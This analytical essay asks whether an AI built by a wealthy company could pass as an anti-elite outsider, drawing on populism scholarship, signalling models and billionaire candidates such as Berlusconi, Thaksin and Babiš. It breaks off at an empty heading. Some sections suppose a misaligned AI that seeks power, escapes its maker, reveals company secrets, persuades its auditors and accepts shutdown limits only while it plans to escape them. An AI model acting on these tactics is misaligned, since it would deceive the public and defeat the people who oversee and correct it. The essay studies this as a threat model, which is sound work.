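# Whether a corporate-built AI can credibly pose as an anti-elite outsider

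## What it means for an AI to claim outsider status

Politicians in many democracies win support by presenting themselves as outsiders, people with no stake in the existing order who will side with the public against those who run it. An AI could in principle present itself the same way. The most important case for AI safety is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend and would not accept. Such a system might prefer to stay hidden, but if it sought political authority openly, it would need many people to see it as their ally against those in power, because people still vote, hold office and decide which systems stay switched on.

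People may well doubt an AI that claims to be an anti-elite outsider, because some of the richest companies and people in the world build and own the leading AI systems. A chatbot that criticises the elite while it runs in one of their data centres looks slightly ridiculous. However, voters have elected billionaires who ran as outsiders.

A lack of skill at argument probably wouldn't hold an AI back. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covered 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than selected human experts with strong incentives to win, including debaters who had been world champions. The paper also raises the possibility that misaligned systems could use persuasion to sway consequential decisions, including the judgments of the people who audit them. But in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has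 little effect on political views* (2026), two months of hidden persuasion barely changed people's views. That leaves open what would happen if an AI asked for trust openly and people accepted that it was on their side.

### Populism, outsiders and elites

Political scientists use the word "populism" more narrowly than newspapers do. In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, Mudde (2004) defined it as an ideology which holds that society is divided into two homogeneous and hostile groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and that politics should express the people's general will. The division is moral, and populists need not describe any real difference in how the two groups behave. The "people" they invoke are usually an imagined part of the population.

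The term "elite" is just as flexible. In practice, it means whoever an audience sees as holding undeserved power, which for some is the rich and for others is politicians, experts or the media. When William Hague led Britain's Conservatives into the 2001 election, he attacked the Labour leadership as "the condescending liberal elite", criticising them for their attitudes and for living in London, and hardly at all for their money.

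Hague was not an outsider, though his speeches made anti-establishment appeals, meaning rhetoric against those in power. In *Populists, Outsiders and Anti-Establishment Politics*, Barr (2009) distinguishes such appeals from a politician's position relative to the party system and the link the politician offers between citizens and government, ideas that scholars often conflated. Barr defines an outsider as someone who rises to prominence as an independent or with a new or newly competitive party, as quoted in *Outsiders and Executive-Legislative Conflict in Latin America* (Carreras, 2014). Colombia's Carlos Gaviria fits this definition because he had no relationship with the established parties, but he was not a populist. *The Resurgence of Populism in Latin America* (Barr, 2017) cites Mexico's Andrés Manuel López Obrador as a populist who was not an outsider, since he had been mayor of Mexico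 City and belonged to an established party when he ran for president in 2006.

The two scholars differ over what makes a populist. Mudde defines populism by its ideas, so he can treat Hague's campaign as mainstream populism. Barr thinks rhetoric alone is not enough, and also requires a direct, top-down bond between leader and followers that bypasses parties and legislatures. Some politicians, such as Alberto Fujimori, meet both definitions. Fujimori was a university professor with no political experience, his party existed to carry his candidacy, and the Peruvian public barely knew him six months before he won the presidency in 1990.

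None of these definitions mentions wealth, and an AI would easily meet most of them. It has no party and no record in office, and it can produce speeches against the establishment on request. It could even form Barr's direct bond. Vuković points out in *Chatbot politicians* that a chatbot can talk to each voter individually and adapt its language to them, which helps create a sense of closeness.

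Populism can also allow for government by technical experts. Mudde cites Canada's Social Credit movement, which wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to work out how to achieve them. An AI could present itself as that kind of expert, but the people most drawn to populism may not want an AI in that role. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence* (König, 2023) analyzes a German survey that predates ChatGPT, in which populists appeared to oppose AI in political decision-making. Support was higher among people who thought that whatever works to satisfy citizens' preferences is fine.

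An AI could meet the definition of an outsider and still persuade nobody. It would also need credibility, which here means that enough of its intended audience believe its claim to be an outsider, and change whom they support as a result, whether or not the claim is true.

### The objection from ownership

The case against that happening has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The public links AI systems to the technology billionaires who own or run the companies behind them.
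2. The public counts those billionaires among the elite.
3. A product inherits its owner's standing.
4. So few people will believe an AI that claims to side with them against the elite.

A corporate-built AI is linked to billionaires through its ownership, which anyone can look up. A company owns the AI, trains it and can alter it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale broke the record of about $75 billion that Elon Musk's SpaceX had set in June. SpaceX had pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed preliminary papers that month but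 does not plan to list until 2027.

OpenAI is a slightly unusual case because a nonprofit foundation controls its commercial arm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the foundation's stake at the end of 2025 and reports that it made about $41 million in grants that year. A company with a charitable parent, or with thousands of small shareholders, could argue that its AI belongs to everyone. This seems unlikely to convince a suspicious audience, because a handful of executives still make the decisions.

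Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* criticises that concentration of decisions. It describes American polls showing hostility to AI across ages and political camps, and considers how much of that hostility is resentment of oligarchs. It suggests that AI has come to symbolise a society in which "tech lords" make all the big choices for their own benefit. This is one commentator's interpretation of the polling, and he presents it as such.

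Others share the general view but disagree about what people are angry at. The newsletter essay *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who in April 2026 defined "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". It also quotes Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, who doubts that most people have formed a new worldview about AI. He thinks they see it as an extension of an economic system they already found unfair. If Sun is right, an AI could not win these people over by being useful, because in her account they object to AI itself as an elite project and don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful. Merchant's view leaves slightly more room, at least in principle, for an AI that people believed was resisting its owners.

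The case against an AI's outsider status depends most on the premise that the AI inherits its maker's elite status, which is also the least secure premise. People buy things every day from companies they dislike. However, there is some evidence that AI systems favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI (Musk's AI company), DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers than to the other companies. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such pattern. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where zero means no favouritism and 1 means total favouritism towards the maker. A voter chatting with one of these systems would be unlikely to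 notice the bias, since it only emerges from large statistical comparisons, but a political opponent could quote the finding to undermine the AI's claim to oppose the powerful.

The reply from wealthy outsiders challenges the second premise. If voters can see a billionaire as outside the elite, then wealth alone does not settle who belongs to it, and the standing of technology billionaires is also open to argument. In a stronger version, voters know the candidate belongs to the elite and back him as its enemy anyway, so the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true. Neither version does much to weaken the claim of inheritance, because a rich candidate can say his money frees him from other people's control, whereas an AI is controlled by its owner.

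Two premises need testing: that an AI inherits its maker's elite status, and that its maker belongs to the elite. For the first, surveys can measure whom people associate with AI and whether they trust a chatbot more than the company that makes it. A wide gap in trust would count against inheritance. Theories of how a person with elite ties can prove independence are also relevant, as are experiments on outsider claims and cases where users took a chatbot for a rebel against its owner. For the second, the campaign record shows whether politicians on the left and right treat Silicon Valley as part of the elite, and the careers of rich candidates show how far wealth alone makes someone part of it.

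Nationality and ethnicity raise a separate difficulty, which would remain even if nobody owned the AI. Mudde remarks that the step from "the nation" to "the people" is easy, and an AI belongs to no nation.

### Who is making the claim

The meaning of an AI's claim to outsider status depends largely on who is behind it. The simplest possibility is that a company markets its own AI as anti-establishment. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a long post in June 2026, alongside news of the company's filing, arguing that AI should be spread widely and not left in the control of a few companies or governments. Altman may well mean it, but a company with no such intention could publish the same post just as easily, which is what economists call cheap talk. The public can also see that the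 company owns the AI.

Alternatively, a party or campaign group could run a political persona on a model that it rents from one of these companies. AI-fronted candidates and even AI ministers already exist, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists several of the candidates. Vuković observes that the developers of such candidates present themselves as political outsiders with blameless reputations. Inheritance is ambiguous in this case because the persona has both a sponsor and a supplier, and voters may know about only one of them. Some voters will ask who is behind the persona. In interviews about a voting-advice chatbot for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), one participant wanted to know about the vested interests of the people behind it before deciding whether to trust it. This was only one person in a small study, but the concern is almost identical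 to the inheritance premise.

An AI that acts against its maker's wishes could truthfully claim to be independent of the company while falsely claiming to be on the public's side. The comparison with billionaire candidates fits this case best, because only here would the AI be pursuing power for itself, as a candidate does. The audience might have no way of recognising such an AI, since a marketing department, a campaign's instructions and a system that nobody controls could all produce the same speech against the elite.

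### How far anyone has tested it

A direct test would randomly vary whether an AI claims to oppose the elite and whether participants hear about the company and people that own it. Researchers would then measure whether the claim changed anyone's political support. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

Several studies have come close to addressing this question. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. The experiment varied only what participants learned about the chatbot from the survey platform. One group saw its actual instructions, including an order to conceal its persuasive goal. Disclosing that intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but this disclosure concerned the chatbot's goal, which is a different matter from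 who owns it.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the closest experiment. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Beforehand, some read a warning that the chatbot's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same warning plus facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Members of both parties in this group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

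Without any warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about training data reduced that drop by 23%, and the version that mentioned Altman reduced it by 28%. A general caution that AI can be biased, which named no party, made no detectable difference. Participants who read about Altman wrote more and argued back harder.

This gives the inheritance premise only modest support. The material about Altman added five percentage points at most, and the margins of error around the two figures overlap so heavily that it may have added nothing. Even with the stronger warning, nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained. DiGiuseppe and Robison also presented Altman as a partisan, and a Republican who distrusts a Biden donor might feel quite differently about a billionaire as such. And the chatbot was arguing for the consensus of academic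 economists, one of the groups that populists like to attack.

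## Theory: how someone tied to an elite can prove independence

An AI that people link to a billionaire would need to convince them that the link doesn't matter. Politicians with rich friends and donors have the same problem, and economists have modelled how they might solve it.

A politician who secretly works for a wealthy interest will deny it as readily as one who doesn't, so a simple denial is cheap talk. Voters need a costly signal, an act by which someone only pretending to be independent would lose too much.

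### Why an honest politician overshoots

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin set out an influential model of such signals in *A Political Theory of Populism* (2013). They wanted to know why voters in countries such as Venezuela kept supporting leaders whose policies hurt most of them. They did not accept the usual answer that such voters are short-sighted, as Egorov explains in Kellogg Insight's *A Populist Paradox* (2010), an article on an early version of the work. Unlike Mudde, they use "populism" for policies that most people support but that leave them worse off. Their model, though, describes how a politician shows that a rich elite doesn't control him.

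Policies in the model lie on a line from left to right. The median voter, who has half the electorate on either side and so decides the election, wants the policy at 0. The elite wants one further right, at r. An honest politician wants 0, like the median voter, and a captured one wants r. (In the simplest version he shares the elite's views, and in another the elite bribes him.) Voters know that a share μ of politicians are honest, but they can't see which type they have in office. Events then run as follows:

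1. The politician in office chooses a policy, x.
2. Voters see only a blurred version of it, s = x + z, where z is random noise.
3. They re-elect him or replace him with a random politician from the same pool.
4. The winner has no further election to worry about, so he does what he wants, which is 0 if he is honest and r if he is captured.

Voters want to keep an honest politician. If they expect honest politicians to choose some policy a in the first term and captured ones to choose b, further to the right, they do best to re-elect the incumbent when what they saw is closer to a than to b. Both types can therefore improve their chances of re-election by moving left.

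Moving left costs an honest politician something, because he ends up with a policy he doesn't like. The model sets this loss at α times the square of the distance from his ideal. In return he is more likely to keep his job, which is worth W to him, and to keep out a successor who might be captured. He stops at the point where one more small step would cost as much as it gained him. The same reasoning applies to the captured politician, and the two policies are:

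a = −½ f [W/α + (1 − μ)r²]

b = r − ½ f [W/α + μr²]

Here f is the amount by which a small step to the left raises the chance of re-election. Everything in the brackets is positive, so a is below zero, and the honest politician moves to the left of 0, the policy that he and the median voter both prefer. He does this because the loss depends on the square of the distance from 0, so a small first step does him almost no harm but already wins him votes.

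The overshoot grows with the value of holding office, the distance between the elite and the median voter, and the share of politicians whom voters suspect of being captured. It is largest when voters' information is neither very good nor very bad, because a slight exaggeration is unnecessary if they can see policy clearly and pointless if they can see almost nothing.

Voters can learn from a left-wing policy only because it hurts a captured politician more than an honest one. But the captured politician moves left too, which limits how much they learn. When half of all politicians are captured, both types shift by the same amount, so voters get more extreme policies but can tell the two apart only as well as if both had been sincere. Egorov told Kellogg Insight that the honest politician may escape this imitation by moving so far left that the captured one stops following him and moves back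 towards what he really wants.

### Cultural positions as evidence of economic loyalty

The politician in the 2013 model already holds office and can prove himself by what he does there. An outsider usually has no such record and can only talk. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics*, extend the idea to campaign rhetoric, on several issues at once. Candidates are either "elite-captured" or "normal", and nothing binds the winner to what he said. The two types differ in their cultural views as well as their economic ones. A candidate finds it costly to campaign on a position far from his real one, and voters hear him through noise, because policy is complicated and media reports garble it. On each issue, his rhetoric works out as:

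rhetoric = true position + λ × (normal type's position − captured type's position) / (2βσ²)

In this formula, β is the cost of misrepresenting oneself on that issue and σ² is the amount of noise. The multiplier λ is the same for every issue, and it rises with the value of office and the strength of the majority's preference for normal candidates.

Other things being equal, candidates exaggerate most where they lose little by misrepresenting their views and voters can easily understand the message. Economic policy has become hard to follow, while a position on abortion or immigration is easy to grasp. *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* (2026), a research brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, contrasts a politician who explains skills mismatches in the labour market with one who blames illegal immigrants for taking the jobs. Campaigns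 can shift towards cultural issues even while voters care more about the economy. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Gallup figures showing that the share of Americans who called the economy extremely important to their presidential vote rose from 38% in 1996 to 52% in 2024.

A voter who worries mostly about wages can treat a candidate's hard line on immigration as evidence that the candidate won't side with business against workers. In the model this inference is correct, because politicians captured by the elite have more cosmopolitan views, which makes the hard line harder for them to take. The inference depends on economic and cultural loyalties going together. If a candidate's rich backers also opposed immigration, he could take the same line without giving anything up, and voters would learn nothing from it about who controlled him.

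Gonnot and Seabright (2021) similarly argue in *Establishment and Outsiders* that candidates who hold extreme positions, or act in ways their own voters disapprove of, may be showing that they don't belong to the political establishment.

Social norms can interfere with this kind of signal. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a penalty for breaking norms helps the less popular type of candidate, because the more popular type can no longer say the things that would set him apart. Companies generally train their chatbots to be polite and even-handed about politics, which looks like a strong norm of this kind. If an AI were independent of its owner but still followed that norm, it would sound much like an AI its owner controlled.

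### Incompetence as insurance against betrayal

Elite ties might matter less if voters simply wanted the ablest person in charge. Di Tella and Rotemberg (2016), in *Populism and the Return of the “Paranoid Style”*, explain why some of them might not. In their model, a leader with competence k finds a way to help voters with probability pk. Whenever he finds one, there is also a probability q that he helps his friends instead. Voters get H if he helps them and L otherwise. The unusual ingredient is B, the extra pain that people feel when they end up with L because someone they trusted betrayed them, and not through bad luck. A voter's expected utility is:

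L + pk(1 − q)(H − L) − pkqB

Competence multiplies both voters' expected material gain and their expected pain from betrayal. When B/(H − L) is greater than (1 − q)/q, the pain outweighs the gain, and voters do better with a less competent leader because he can do less to cheat them, even though he can also do less for them. If voters expect betrayal half the time, this happens when B exceeds the material gain, H − L. If they expect it 80% of the time, B only has to exceed a quarter of that gain.

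Di Tella and Rotemberg looked for this effect in 3,532 responses to an online survey conducted shortly before the 2016 American presidential election. Half the sample first answered three questions about the importance of competence in policymaking. On average, this did not change support for Donald Trump, whom participants rated as less competent than Hillary Clinton. But it raised his support by about 5 percentage points among rural participants, and by about 7 points among white participants in cities and suburbs who had little or no college education. Among everyone else, his support fell by more than 5 points.

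They call this evidence "minimal", which seems fair. The questions were very short, and several estimates miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rural participants were also less inclined to agree that technical knowledge helps politicians, so some may have been rejecting expertise itself rather than guarding against betrayal.

The model still implies poor prospects for a corporate AI. Companies market these systems as competent, and a highly capable AI that people expect to serve its owner has both a high k and a high q, which is the worst case. Candidates who say they are too rich to be bought are in effect claiming a low q. An AI can't make that claim because it has no fortune of its own.

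B is harder to guess. The laboratory experiments behind the model compare losing out because of another person with losing out by chance, and a machine might fall somewhere in between. People might not feel betrayed by software, but they could still feel betrayed by the company that made it.

### When criticism from the elite helps

Attacks from an elite might convince people that a politician is independent of it when his own words can't. *A Model of Populism as a Conspiracy Theory* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2025) considers a politician who spreads a false story that the intellectual elite is conspiring against him because it dislikes his ideology. An earlier version, *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities* (2024), treats this elite as the news media, which has fairly accurate information about whether the politician is any good.

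In reality the journalists report what they find. In the story they always criticise him, however good he is. Some voters are receptive, which means that once they hear the story they give it some probability, c. When such a voter then sees criticism, he reasons that conspirators would certainly have produced it, whereas honest journalists only might have. The conspiracy now looks more likely to him, and so does the possibility that the politician is good. If g is the probability he originally gave to the politician being good, and π is the probability that the journalists' information is right, his new belief is:

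cg / [c + (1 − c)π(1 − g)]

With praise, by contrast, the voter's belief that the politician is good falls to zero. In the model, praise could only have come from honest journalists, and a politician who faces honest journalists spreads the story only if he is bad.

The boost from criticism is smaller than it first appears. If the journalists are nearly always right, π is close to 1, and the criticism barely changes what the voter believed after the story alone. Most of the difference between criticism and praise comes from the damage praise would do.

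Szeidl and Szucs note that Donald Trump's support among Republican voters rose in 2023, the year he was criminally indicted four times. In a survey of 488 Republicans who intended to vote in the party's primary, 41% said an indictment made them more likely to vote for him and 4% said less likely. People don't reliably report why they support someone, so this is weak evidence that the indictments caused the rise. Szeidl and Szucs also find that scandals led Trump-supporting Republicans to give more money to the House candidates involved, which is more reliable evidence than survey answers.

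They also mention a simpler mechanism that they find plausible but left out of the model. Voters may take the elite's criticism of a politician as a sign that the politician really does oppose the elite. This mechanism matters most for an AI trying to prove its independence. Some people might trust the AI more if its maker publicly condemned it or tried to take it offline.

However, the story is believable only if the elite dislikes the politician so much that it would want him gone even if he were good at the job. Szeidl and Szucs argue that this is why Richard Nixon lost Republican support after Watergate. He led what was then the party of the more educated, so he couldn't credibly claim that the intellectual elite was plotting to remove him. An AI company has a similar problem. It makes money from its AI, so people may doubt that it would want to destroy its own product, and suspect that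 the company and the AI have staged the quarrel.

### What a denunciation would prove

Suppose an AI denounces the company that owns it. For illustration, assume people initially think there is a 0.3 probability that the AI is independent of its owner, and that an independent AI would denounce its owner with probability 0.8. How much the denunciation should change their estimate then depends on how likely a controlled AI would be to do the same.

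In this example, an observer starts with a 0.3 probability that the AI is independent, and an independent AI would make the denunciation with probability 0.8. If a controlled AI would make it with probability 0.6, Bayes' rule raises the observer's belief in independence only slightly, to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.36. If a controlled AI would make it with probability only 0.05, the belief rises to about 0.87.

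| Chance that a controlled AI would denounce its owner | Belief in independence after a denunciation | Belief in independence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

It makes little difference how outspoken an independent AI would be. Even if it were certain to denounce its owner, belief in its independence would rise only to 0.42 in the first case. Repeated denunciations don't help much either. Ten would be strong evidence if each one separately tested whether the owner would allow it, but the owner could have allowed all ten in a single decision.

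### Whether the models carry over to an AI

Silence does some damage in both rows of the table, so an owner who wanted its AI to look independent would have a reason to script some dissent. A company can easily train a chatbot to criticise it, and might look more honest as a result. Some chatbots already contradict their owners in public, which they could do while still under their owners' control. The 0.6 in the example therefore seems closer to the truth than the 0.05, at least for ordinary criticism.

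In their 2026 model, Acemoglu and colleagues describe cheap talk as the case where the cost of misrepresentation, β, is very low. They can guarantee that their solution is unique if that cost, combined with the noise, is large enough relative to what a candidate gains by winning. A scripted AI seems to clearly fail that condition.

It is also unclear what an AI has to lose. A politician who turns on his backers may lose his donors, his friends and a comfortable job after he leaves office. An AI with goals of its own might count retraining or shutdown as a loss, because nothing would then be pursuing those goals. But an audience can't see whether an AI has such goals, and even a shutdown may not be permanent, since the company can keep a copy of the AI and restore it later.

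A costly signal is still possible, since the cost could fall on the AI's owner. A speech against billionaires costs a company almost nothing. If the AI's statements drove away large customers or exposed serious wrongdoing, people would have more reason to believe that the company hadn't approved them. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because a company that hoped to gain political power through its AI might accept large losses. In the 2013 model, a captured politician likewise moves further from the policy he wants when office is worth more to him.

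Retraining is probably the more serious difficulty. In the models, a politician's type is fixed, so one who proves his independence before the election is still independent after it. But a company can retrain an AI after people have come to trust it. Suppose the strong evidence in the example raises people's belief that the AI is independent to 0.87, but they also see a 40% chance that the owner will later regain control. Their belief that it will stay independent is then only 0.52. The company could publish the AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could keep an unaltered copy, but whoever ran that copy could also alter it.

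Politicians also do much of their campaigning in public, where journalists and rivals can compare their speeches. In the 2026 model, all voters likewise receive the same noisy signal. A chatbot talks to each person separately and adapts to them, as Vuković observed, so it could attack its owner to one user and defend it to another. A user who heard only the attack would overestimate it as evidence of the chatbot's independence. Auditors with access to the training records and a large sample of conversations could check some of this without relying on the AI's own claims.

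### Free of its makers, or on the public's side

In the signalling models, independence from the elite is always good news for the median voter, because there are only two types of politician and the one who isn't captured wants roughly what that voter wants. An AI could be a third type, which nobody controls and which wants something else entirely.

A misaligned AI that had escaped its company's control might have excellent proof of its independence. The company might be trying to shut it down, and the AI could readily reveal the company's secrets because it would have no stake in the company's reputation. This would distinguish it from an AI that was still working for its owner, but not from an independent AI that was on the public's side, because neither would lose much by acting this way.

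Suppose again that the estimated probability that the AI is independent has reached 0.87. Suppose also that half of all independent AIs would be on the public's side, and that they are as likely to denounce their owners as the other half. The probability that this AI is both independent and on the public's side is then about 0.44. Someone who treated its break with the company as proof of loyalty to the public would put that probability at 0.87.

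People could easily make this mistake, and populism encourages it. If society consists only of the people and the elite, anyone who has broken with the elite must belong with the people. People who cared only about independence could also make the opposite mistake. They would reject an AI that a company fully controls, even though it might serve the public reasonably well if the law and the company's own interests pushed it that way.

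To show that it was on the public's side, an AI would need to do something that required little sacrifice if it shared the public's goals but a large one if it wanted power. The obvious candidates are accepting limits on its authority and letting people switch it off. But a misaligned AI that expected to escape those limits later would lose little by accepting them now, much as a captured politician accepts a left-wing policy for one term because he can do as he likes in the next. And if the company controlled the off switch, the AI would give up its independence from the company by accepting it.

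## Case record: rich insiders who ran as outsiders

Some very rich people have won national elections while presenting themselves as outsiders. People usually cite these cases in reply to doubts that a corporate-built AI could pass as an outsider. The cases give the idea some support, but how much depends on how often such candidates win and whether people voted for them because they believed the claim.

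### How often billionaires run and win

Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023), in *Billionaire Politicians*, counted how many of the world's billionaires had gone into politics. They started from the list Forbes magazine published in 2017, which gave them 2,072 people. With research assistants who could read the relevant languages, they looked for every formal post each person had held or sought up to the end of 2020. They counted seats in parliament, cabinet posts, governorships and ambassadorships, but not places on advisory commissions. They also excluded 37 people who had political careers before they got rich.

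In total, 242 billionaires, or 11.7%, had held or sought office. That is a high rate, given that fewer than 4% of Americans who have considered running for office go on to do so, even in the professions that produce most politicians. But autocracies account for much of the total. About 29% of billionaires in autocracies had held or sought office, compared with about 5% in democracies and 3.7% in the United States. Good Authority's *Trump is filling his cabinet with billionaires. We’re not surprised* (2024) gives the rate as 36.4% in China and 21.3% in Russia, which together supply about half of the billionaire politicians in the data. A billionaire in China's parliament has the ruling party's approval and very little power, and he never had to convince the public that he was on its side.

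Outside China, direct elections account for 56% of the offices that billionaires held or sought. The rest came through appointments or through votes in some other body, such as a parliament. A minister needs the confidence of whoever appoints him but doesn't need a reputation as an outsider. After his 2024 victory, Donald Trump picked the Wall Street financiers Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent for economic posts, and asked Elon Musk and the biotech entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead a new Department of Government Efficiency. A government that found an AI useful could likewise give it authority, whatever the public thought of its maker.

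Krcmaric and colleagues found 198 direct elections with a billionaire candidate, and the billionaire won 158 of them, or 80%. They attribute this to personal money, ownership of media companies and the freedom to wait for a favourable contest. The figure probably overstates a newcomer's chances, because each term in office counts separately, so one popular legislator can account for several wins, and because the data aren't limited to democracies.

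Kamarck and Muchnick (2025), in *Are the very rich taking over American politics?*, found a much lower rate. Between 2018 and 2024, 183 candidates for Congress or the presidency put more than $1 million of their own money into their campaigns. Only 33 (18%) won, and seven of those were incumbents. Most of these candidates were presumably far from being billionaires, and the count includes people who lost in primaries, so both rates can be right.

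Neither rate measures how well outsider claims work. Krcmaric and colleagues used expert ratings of anti-elite and people-centred rhetoric to check whether billionaire politicians tend to be populists. They found the politicians spread fairly evenly around the median. Most joined parties on the right, and many presumably ran as ordinary conservatives. The famous rich men who ran against the establishment are a small and unusual part of the record.

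### Berlusconi and the voters without a party

Silvio Berlusconi had long belonged to Italy's elite when he founded his party, Forza Italia, in January 1994. Through his holding company, Fininvest, he owned the country's three main private television channels. He was also close to Bettino Craxi, the Socialist prime minister whose decrees had kept those channels on the air in the 1980s after magistrates tried to black them out. By 1994, corruption investigations had wrecked Craxi's party and the four others that had governed with it, leaving millions of people who feared the left without an obvious party to vote for.

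Berlusconi said he was a successful businessman giving up a comfortable life to save the country. To answer the charge that he had too many vested interests, he handed control of his media empire to a new president, Fedele Confalonieri, in December 1993. The Independent's timeline of the campaign described Confalonieri as a close friend and adviser. Berlusconi gave up little by this move, since he still owned the company and could expect his friend to look after it.

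Berlusconi's company, Fininvest, also gave him a party, Forza Italia. Antifascist Europe's *Forza Italia*, a hostile profile by a campaign group, calls it a "company-party" that leading Fininvest figures helped to found and that made wide use of his television networks. The party won 21% of the vote in March 1994, more than any other, and with his allies' seats he became prime minister. Some of his voters surely believed he was a new kind of politician, but others may have seen him as a survivor of the old order and still preferred him to the left.

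### Thaksin, who attacked the elite after he had won

The order of events was different for Thaksin Shinawatra in Thailand, though writers often put him in the same group. Before his 2001 campaign, he had become the country's richest man through telecommunications, helped by his state connections, and had served as foreign minister and twice as deputy prime minister. The World Populism Dataset's *Case notes*, which rate the rhetoric of Thai parties, leave that campaign out of the dataset because it made no fundamental attack on an elite. His party, Thai Rak Thai, offered subsidised health care, relief on farm debts and small loans for villages. In its publicity, the party presented him as a poor boy who had become a rich businessman, and he wore suits and quoted Bill Gates.

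*Corruption, Governance and Globalisation* (Phongpaichit, 2003) recounts how it emerged shortly before the election that Thaksin had left billions of baht, held in the names of his housemaid, driver, cook and gardener, out of his declaration of assets. He called this an honest mistake and argued that he couldn't be corrupt because he already had plenty of money. He said other politicians treated politics as a business, whereas he had made his fortune before entering it. That argument holds only if a rich man stops wanting more and won't use his office to help the companies he already has.

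Thaksin's party won 11 million votes in 2001, according to Tejapira's *Toppling Thaksin*. He seems to have started attacking the elite after that election, while he waited for the Constitutional Court to rule on his assets. He described the case as a conspiracy by the ruling elite against him and the people who had elected him. The court cleared him by eight votes to seven. In 2005 his party won 19 million votes. After the army overthrew him in 2006, he attacked the elite openly and often.

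By then many poor voters had their own reasons to trust Thaksin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Thailand's State Capitalism* quotes a store owner near Chiang Mai who called him "the first politician who listened to poor people". His company had also bought into iTV, a national television station, before he took office, but health care and loans probably won him more support than airtime did. Szeidl and Szucs model the kind of story in which powerful people want to remove a politician, and that story became very believable in Thaksin's case after soldiers removed him.

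His case is therefore weak evidence that a billionaire can win office by posing as an enemy of the elite, but better evidence that someone who has already helped people can later claim to oppose the elite. This matters for AI because people might rely on a useful system for years before it said anything about whose side it was on.

### Trump's inside knowledge

Donald Trump gave the stronger version of the wealthy outsider's reply by openly presenting his elite ties as a qualification. In the first Republican debate of the 2016 campaign, he said that he had given money to politicians and that they were there for him when he later needed something. At the party's convention, he said that nobody knew the system better than he did, which was why he alone could fix it.

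Trump also said he was paying for his own campaign. Brookings' *Billionaires win when they run for office around the world*, a commentary from the time of the primaries, argues that cynical voters see billionaires as "white knights who are too rich to be bought", and that Trump regularly played to this perception. It offers no survey evidence that voters think this way. Trump put about $66 million into the campaign but turned to donors for the general election, and his supporters mostly stayed with him. Perhaps they cared less about who was paying than about his blunt, rude way of talking, which was quite unlike that of other candidates. His image as a self-made man may have helped too, and experimenters have since tested its effect by telling voters about his father's money.

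Donald Trump was famous from years of presenting *The Apprentice* and had a large following on Twitter. He owned no television network or newspaper, but news channels broadcast his rallies at length for free. After the primaries, he also had the Republican Party's organisation.

Trump won 46% of the vote, nearly 2.9 million votes fewer than Hillary Clinton, but took the presidency through the Electoral College. Most of his votes came from people who normally vote Republican. The outsider claim probably helped him more in the primaries, where he won about 45% against a field of mostly politicians. After his victory, according to Good Authority, he said he wanted "people who have made a fortune" in his administration. He still won again in 2024, so many of his supporters evidently don't define the elite by money.

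### Babiš, who kept the claim in office

Andrej Babiš has kept up the claim to be an outsider longer than most. His conglomerate, Agrofert, became one of the largest companies in the Czech Republic, with businesses in farming, food and chemicals, and it received large public subsidies. In 2011 he founded and funded a political movement called ANO. One of its early slogans was that its members weren't like politicians, because they worked hard. In 2013 Agrofert bought the publisher of two national newspapers.

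ANO won 19% of the vote in 2013, and Babiš became finance minister. He became prime minister after it won 30% in 2017, and ANO lost power in 2021. He returned as prime minister in December 2025, after ANO had won about 35%. By then he had spent years in government and was an outsider only in his rhetoric. Prosecutors had also charged him with subsidy fraud, which he denied and called a political attack.

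He faced questions about Agrofert throughout. He moved the company into trust funds in 2017, but European Commission auditors concluded that he still controlled it. Before his latest appointment, he promised to give it up for good by placing it in an independent trust, from which his children would inherit it after his death. If he keeps this promise, he will have given up far more than Berlusconi did in his arrangement with Confalonieri. But the promise can't explain why he won, because voters had already chosen ANO when he made it.

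### Losing with a similar share of the vote

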